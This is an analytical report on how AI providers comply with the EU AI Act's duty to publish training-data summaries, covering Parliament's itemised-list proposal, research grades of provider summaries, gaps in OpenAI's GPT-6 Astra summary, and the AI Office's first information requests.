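|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshot | Name and link | Name, date and legal basis | Name and details of filtering |
| Small scraped site | No domain | Page address and date | No domain below the cut-off |
| Undisclosed private dataset | General description | Name, date and legal basis | Name and origin |
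| Small public collection | General description | Name, date and any identifiers | Name and origin |

Either design would have given the novelist the name of the private dataset or the book collection. Only the French design would have revealed the small site, but it would have required lists with billions of lines. Bensamoun and colleagues thought such lists manageable for companies that build models with billions of parameters. They accepted that the lists would include pages the provider later filtered out. Those pages would still matter legally, because harvesting a page already involves copying it.

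### Parliament's list and presumption

The Parliament went further than either design in its resolution of 10 March 2026. The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). Eight days earlier, in a letter published by ECSA as *Europe’s authors, performers, and other artists and cultural workers* (2026), 14 creators' organisations that had signed the July statement urged MEPs to support the text. No publishers or record companies signed the letter, and its detailed requests on transparency were about labelling AI output.

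The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) says that transparency must consist of "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content". It denies that such information is a trade secret, and suggests that providers could report to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU Intellectual Property Office, which would notify rightsholders. That would answer much of the secrecy objection, since competitors would not need to see the list.

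The resolution is not binding, and the list would be very hard to produce. Copyright arises without registration, so almost every blog post and holiday photograph could count as an item. SCL's *MEPs issue report on copyright and AI*, written for technology lawyers, says the demand "doesn't sound entirely realistic".

Members also called for a rebuttable presumption of use. If a provider had not fully met the resolution's transparency obligations, a court would assume that it had used the claimant's work unless the provider proved otherwise. The provider, which has the data, would have to show that the novelist's book was not in it, so she would no longer have to find the forum or the data broker. But the transparency obligations include the itemised list, so a provider could complete the Commission's template correctly and still face the presumption. A presumption tied to the template itself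 would be easier to defend, but it would not help her in any of the four cases, because the provider completed the template correctly in each.

Members also asked the European Commission to improve the template. In its 2026 reply, the Commission defended the existing version, promised to review it where necessary, and said it would "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get information. It did not commit to a presumption.

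### From disclosure to a claim

Even a better template may not be enough. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish documents that describe training data from access to the data itself. The Commission's template provides only description. They argue that a creator needs at least "membership access" to find out whether a model was trained on her work, meaning that she can submit a text and get a yes or no. They call the difference between what a law promises and what it makes companies disclose a "specification gap".

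Even a yes-or-no service has problems. A search for exact wording would miss a translation of the novel, and checking a "no" requires access to the training data. The model's output is unreliable evidence, since a model may never reproduce a book in its training data and can sometimes complete a passage that wasn't.

Shen and colleagues call the failure to check disclosures an "enforcement gap" and compare it with American food labelling, where officials found in 1994 that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. They acknowledge that the EU has stronger enforcement powers than California, whose similar law they also examine, but the EU still has to use those powers.

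They also describe an "impact gap", meaning that disclosure may change nothing if readers can't use it or companies have no reason to behave differently. They want intermediaries to analyse the information because long lists would overwhelm most individual authors. In copyright, collecting societies could search on behalf of thousands of members, so this objection seems less serious than the problem of verification.

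Proof of use would not decide the novelist's case either. If the provider took a pirated copy, she could argue that it lacked the lawful access required by the mining exception. If it scraped the text from her publisher's site, the case could depend on whether the opt-out was in place on the day of the crawl, and the template does not require the provider to disclose that date.

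## What providers have published and how the duty is enforced

The duty to publish a summary has applied to every new general-purpose model on the EU market since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office had no power to enforce it until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish one.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The maximum is €15 million for providers with a turnover of up to €500 million, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

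In its explanatory notice, the European Commission says that the AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly and may request corrections. The Office will not assess individual works or check whether a provider used particular content, so a novelist who suspects that a provider copied her book can't expect the Office to find out for her. A missing list of domains is much easier to detect, because an official can see the omission from the form alone.

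### The first year

Most large companies ignored the template at first. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) noted that some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* also reported that the leading commercial developers gave only broad descriptions, without specific sources.

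Google and OpenAI told reporters that month that they were still working to understand the requirements. Mistral did not reply. The wording of one field, the list of domains, was unclear, as Bertuzzi had reported, but that doesn't explain why the companies did not publish the rest of the form. Several small projects had completed it.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* offers a simpler explanation, that providers were buying time and waiting for someone else to publish the first full summary. The dates on OpenAI's documents fit this. GPT-5.5 went on the EU market on 23 April 2026, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, 97 days later and four days before enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) followed a day later. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AI Office could impose fines, and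 the summary for that model is dated 2 September, the day before its release.

### Grading the first five documents

Blankvoort and colleagues divided the template into 242 checks, such as one for the provider's name and another for its contact details. Each check measures one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which is meant to show whether a rightsholder or other reader could act on the information.

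An evaluator gives 1 point for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one and 0 for a missing or inadequate one, then multiplies the score by a weight for the question's importance. Questions about specific data sources carry more weight than general ones. The researchers average the results for each part of the form, combine them into two percentages and convert those into letter grades. They leave out questions that don't apply, so a provider that used no synthetic data doesn't lose points for not describing any.

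They found four public summaries and a fifth document that resembled one:

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% (A) | 97.14% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.02% (B+) | 71.11% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 86.97% (B+) | 94.74% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.50% (B+) | 86.01% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.30% (D) | 24.54% (F) |

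The Apertus summary follows the template closely but lost a few points for including irrelevant information. SpeakLeash, a Polish open project, lost points for referring readers to other papers for details of its public datasets. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data, so its high marks were easier to earn.

Microsoft's document for Phi-4 left out the section on user data. When asked whether it had used public data, the company answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The F is a fair mark for the document, but it is not evidence that Microsoft breached the Act. Microsoft had not labelled the document as its AI Act summary, and because it released Phi-4 in December 2024, it has until August 2027 to publish one.

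The scores have other weaknesses. The researchers chose the weights themselves. One researcher scored each document and another verified the result, which is a weaker check than two people scoring independently. They counted optional fields as required to reward providers that disclosed more, so a provider can lose marks without breaking any rule. They had not tested the method with rightsholders or providers. Mozilla, which had campaigned for a more detailed template, paid for the study and employs one of its authors.

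The published totals also don't match the simple average of section scores that the paper describes. For usefulness, Bielik's sections average about 83% and SmolLM3's about 70%, so a simple average would reverse their order in the table. The weights may account for the difference. Apertus comes first and Phi-4 last either way, so the study is good evidence that a small team can complete the form well. It is less reliable for ranking the documents between those two.

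### From five documents to 80

Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, keeps a public tracker. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that by 7 August 2026 it had found 39 summaries, graded 38 of them and concluded that 20 models lacked one. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models whose summaries the lab thought were missing.

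The count of missing summaries is preliminary, and some summaries counted as missing may exist. The lab found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages only after a long manual search, and OpenAI links to its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act instead of the models' own documentation. The difficulty of finding summaries is itself a problem, since the Commission wants them to be clearly visible and to accompany the model.

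Providers and researchers may also disagree about which models a summary covers. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries, but it writes single documents for whole families of models. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lab could not find one for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says they apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". This wording is too vague for the template, which requires a shared summary to name each version it covers.

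The grades in early December show a wide gap between the best-known laboratories and some small open projects:

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | B+ to A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
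| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |

Part of the gap comes from the kind of data each provider uses. The developer of Apertus had no scraped websites or user data to report in the summary covered by the January study, and a developer that relies on open datasets can name and link to them at little commercial risk. OpenAI has to describe licences, purchases, its own crawling and data from millions of users. Larger companies do not always get lower grades. NVIDIA got a B for transparency for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, while Midjourney, which is far smaller, got a D.

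Chinese developers have been slow to publish. In August the lab found a summary from only one, MiniMax. By December it had also graded summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's was among the worst, with a D+ on both measures.

### No names in the list of domains

In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires a list of the top 10% of domains. A month later, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers its flagship model, still named none. The field for domain names lists only types of site, such as research repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". The sentence listing them also appears in the GPT-5.5 summary.

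The finding for Google, Anthropic and Mistral dates from August. Their December grades for usefulness, C or D+, give little reason to think they have added lists since.

In the template, the European Commission asks for a list of domain names, gives "example.com" as the format and suggests a downloadable file. A phrase like "community and general-interest sites" does not fit that format, although OpenAI could point out that the Commission describes the list in its explanatory notice as a summary "in a summarised narrative form". The confusion over how to rank the domains does not excuse leaving out the names, since every way of ranking them would produce some.

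This omission hurts newspapers most. The list was the only part of the template from which a publisher could have learned that a provider had used its site, and OpenAI's summary contains nothing a publisher could check against its own domain. Authors may wonder about the document-sharing services, where readers sometimes post whole books, but they can't tell which ones OpenAI crawled.

Several other answers for GPT-6 Astra also give little detail. OpenAI ticked the highest size band for text, images, audio and video. In describing the text, it mentioned reference works, technical documentation and source code but not fiction or journalism, and in describing the audio, it didn't mention music. These may fall under "other text" or "publicly available audio data", so OpenAI may still have trained on them.

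OpenAI says it used public datasets of text, images, audio and video, but the only one it names is Common Crawl, for text. Under the 3% rule, this answer can be complete only if no public dataset held more than 3% of the public images, and the same for audio and video. Thirty-three datasets at 3% each would total only 99%, so a complete answer would mean that OpenAI used at least 34 public datasets for each of those three types. That is possible for a company of its size, but surprising, and the AI Office could settle the question by asking for the full list.

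OpenAI doesn't say which snapshots of Common Crawl it used, and the lab found the same omission in most summaries. Common Crawl keeps publishing new snapshots, so a publisher looking for its pages doesn't know which ones to search.

When asked whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders, OpenAI added a third box, "Other", instead of ticking "yes" or "no". It explained that its partnerships "may include" access to non-public archives. OpenAI describes data from other private suppliers only as spanning "a diverse set of domains and contexts". It doesn't give the languages or say whether the material was under copyright, although both are requested in the template.

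The summary gives the crawling period as March 2013 to May 2026 and lists one crawler, GPTBot. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so either someone else collected the earliest material or the dates refer to something other than the crawl. The summary doesn't specify which.

Some of the information is useful. OpenAI says that it also applies a site's robots.txt instructions for GPTBot, where available, to pages in public web datasets. Blocking GPTBot may therefore also keep a site's pages in Common Crawl out of training. OpenAI also uses a US government list of notorious piracy markets when deciding which sites to exclude. But robots.txt is the only opt-out method it names, so authors who relied on metadata in their files have little assurance that their opt-outs will be respected.

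The AI Accountability Lab's grades understate how much is missing. Its page for GPT-5.5 gives the section on scraped data 73.11% for transparency, even though that section doesn't name a single site. The lab also gives the section 24.1% for usefulness, which is closer to its value to a rightsholder.

The August review found further gaps at other companies. Mistral did not name its crawlers, so website owners can't look for them in server logs or block them by name. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters against illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. The summaries also mentioned none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, but the lab found no scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. A provider being sued over its data has a reason to name as few sources as possible, because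 any source it names could become evidence.

### The first formal requests

During the first year, the AI Office concentrated on helping providers and on what *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, calls "technical compliance dialogues". It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties.

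The requests concerned the summaries at least in part. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. On her account, a company that had published a form without any domain names would have received a request only if it had also left the informal questions unanswered, so the Commission was pursuing missing summaries before inadequate ones.

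Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they were among them.

A request for information is an early step and doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach. The provider is legally required to answer. If it doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply. The Commission can also evaluate a model or ask the provider to take specific measures. As a last resort, it can fine the provider for breaking the underlying rules.

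The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, says that the AI Office is "currently investigating compliance regarding public summaries". Euractiv's report of 26 August describes requests for information but no formal proceedings against a named provider, so the investigation may consist only of those requests. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a corrective order over a public summary.

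The enforcement reported publicly in the autumn concerned safety. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in mid-October. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about incidents involving their models, including how many there had been and how they had affected the EU. An open letter that month urged EU leaders to use every enforcement power in the Act, but it focused on dangerous capabilities and did not address training data.

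Providers could still be fined despite the delay. In October, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) reported that draft procedural rules would give the AI Office a five-year limitation period for fines. Any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. An employee who knows which sites a company crawled could be more useful than outside researchers, who can see that a list is missing but not what should be on it.

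The Commission has not yet used its power to revise the template, although the explanatory notice allowed for a review even before enforcement began. In late August 2026, the French download page, *Avis explicatif et modèle pour le résumé public du contenu* (2025), still had the version of 24 July 2025. Blankvoort and colleagues had recommended adding structured questions about the document itself, such as its version and publication date, and a guide to what providers should enter in specific fields. A guide could settle how to rank the domains and how to identify a Common Crawl snapshot. The AI Office doesn't need a guide to ask OpenAI for its list, because the existing template already requires it.
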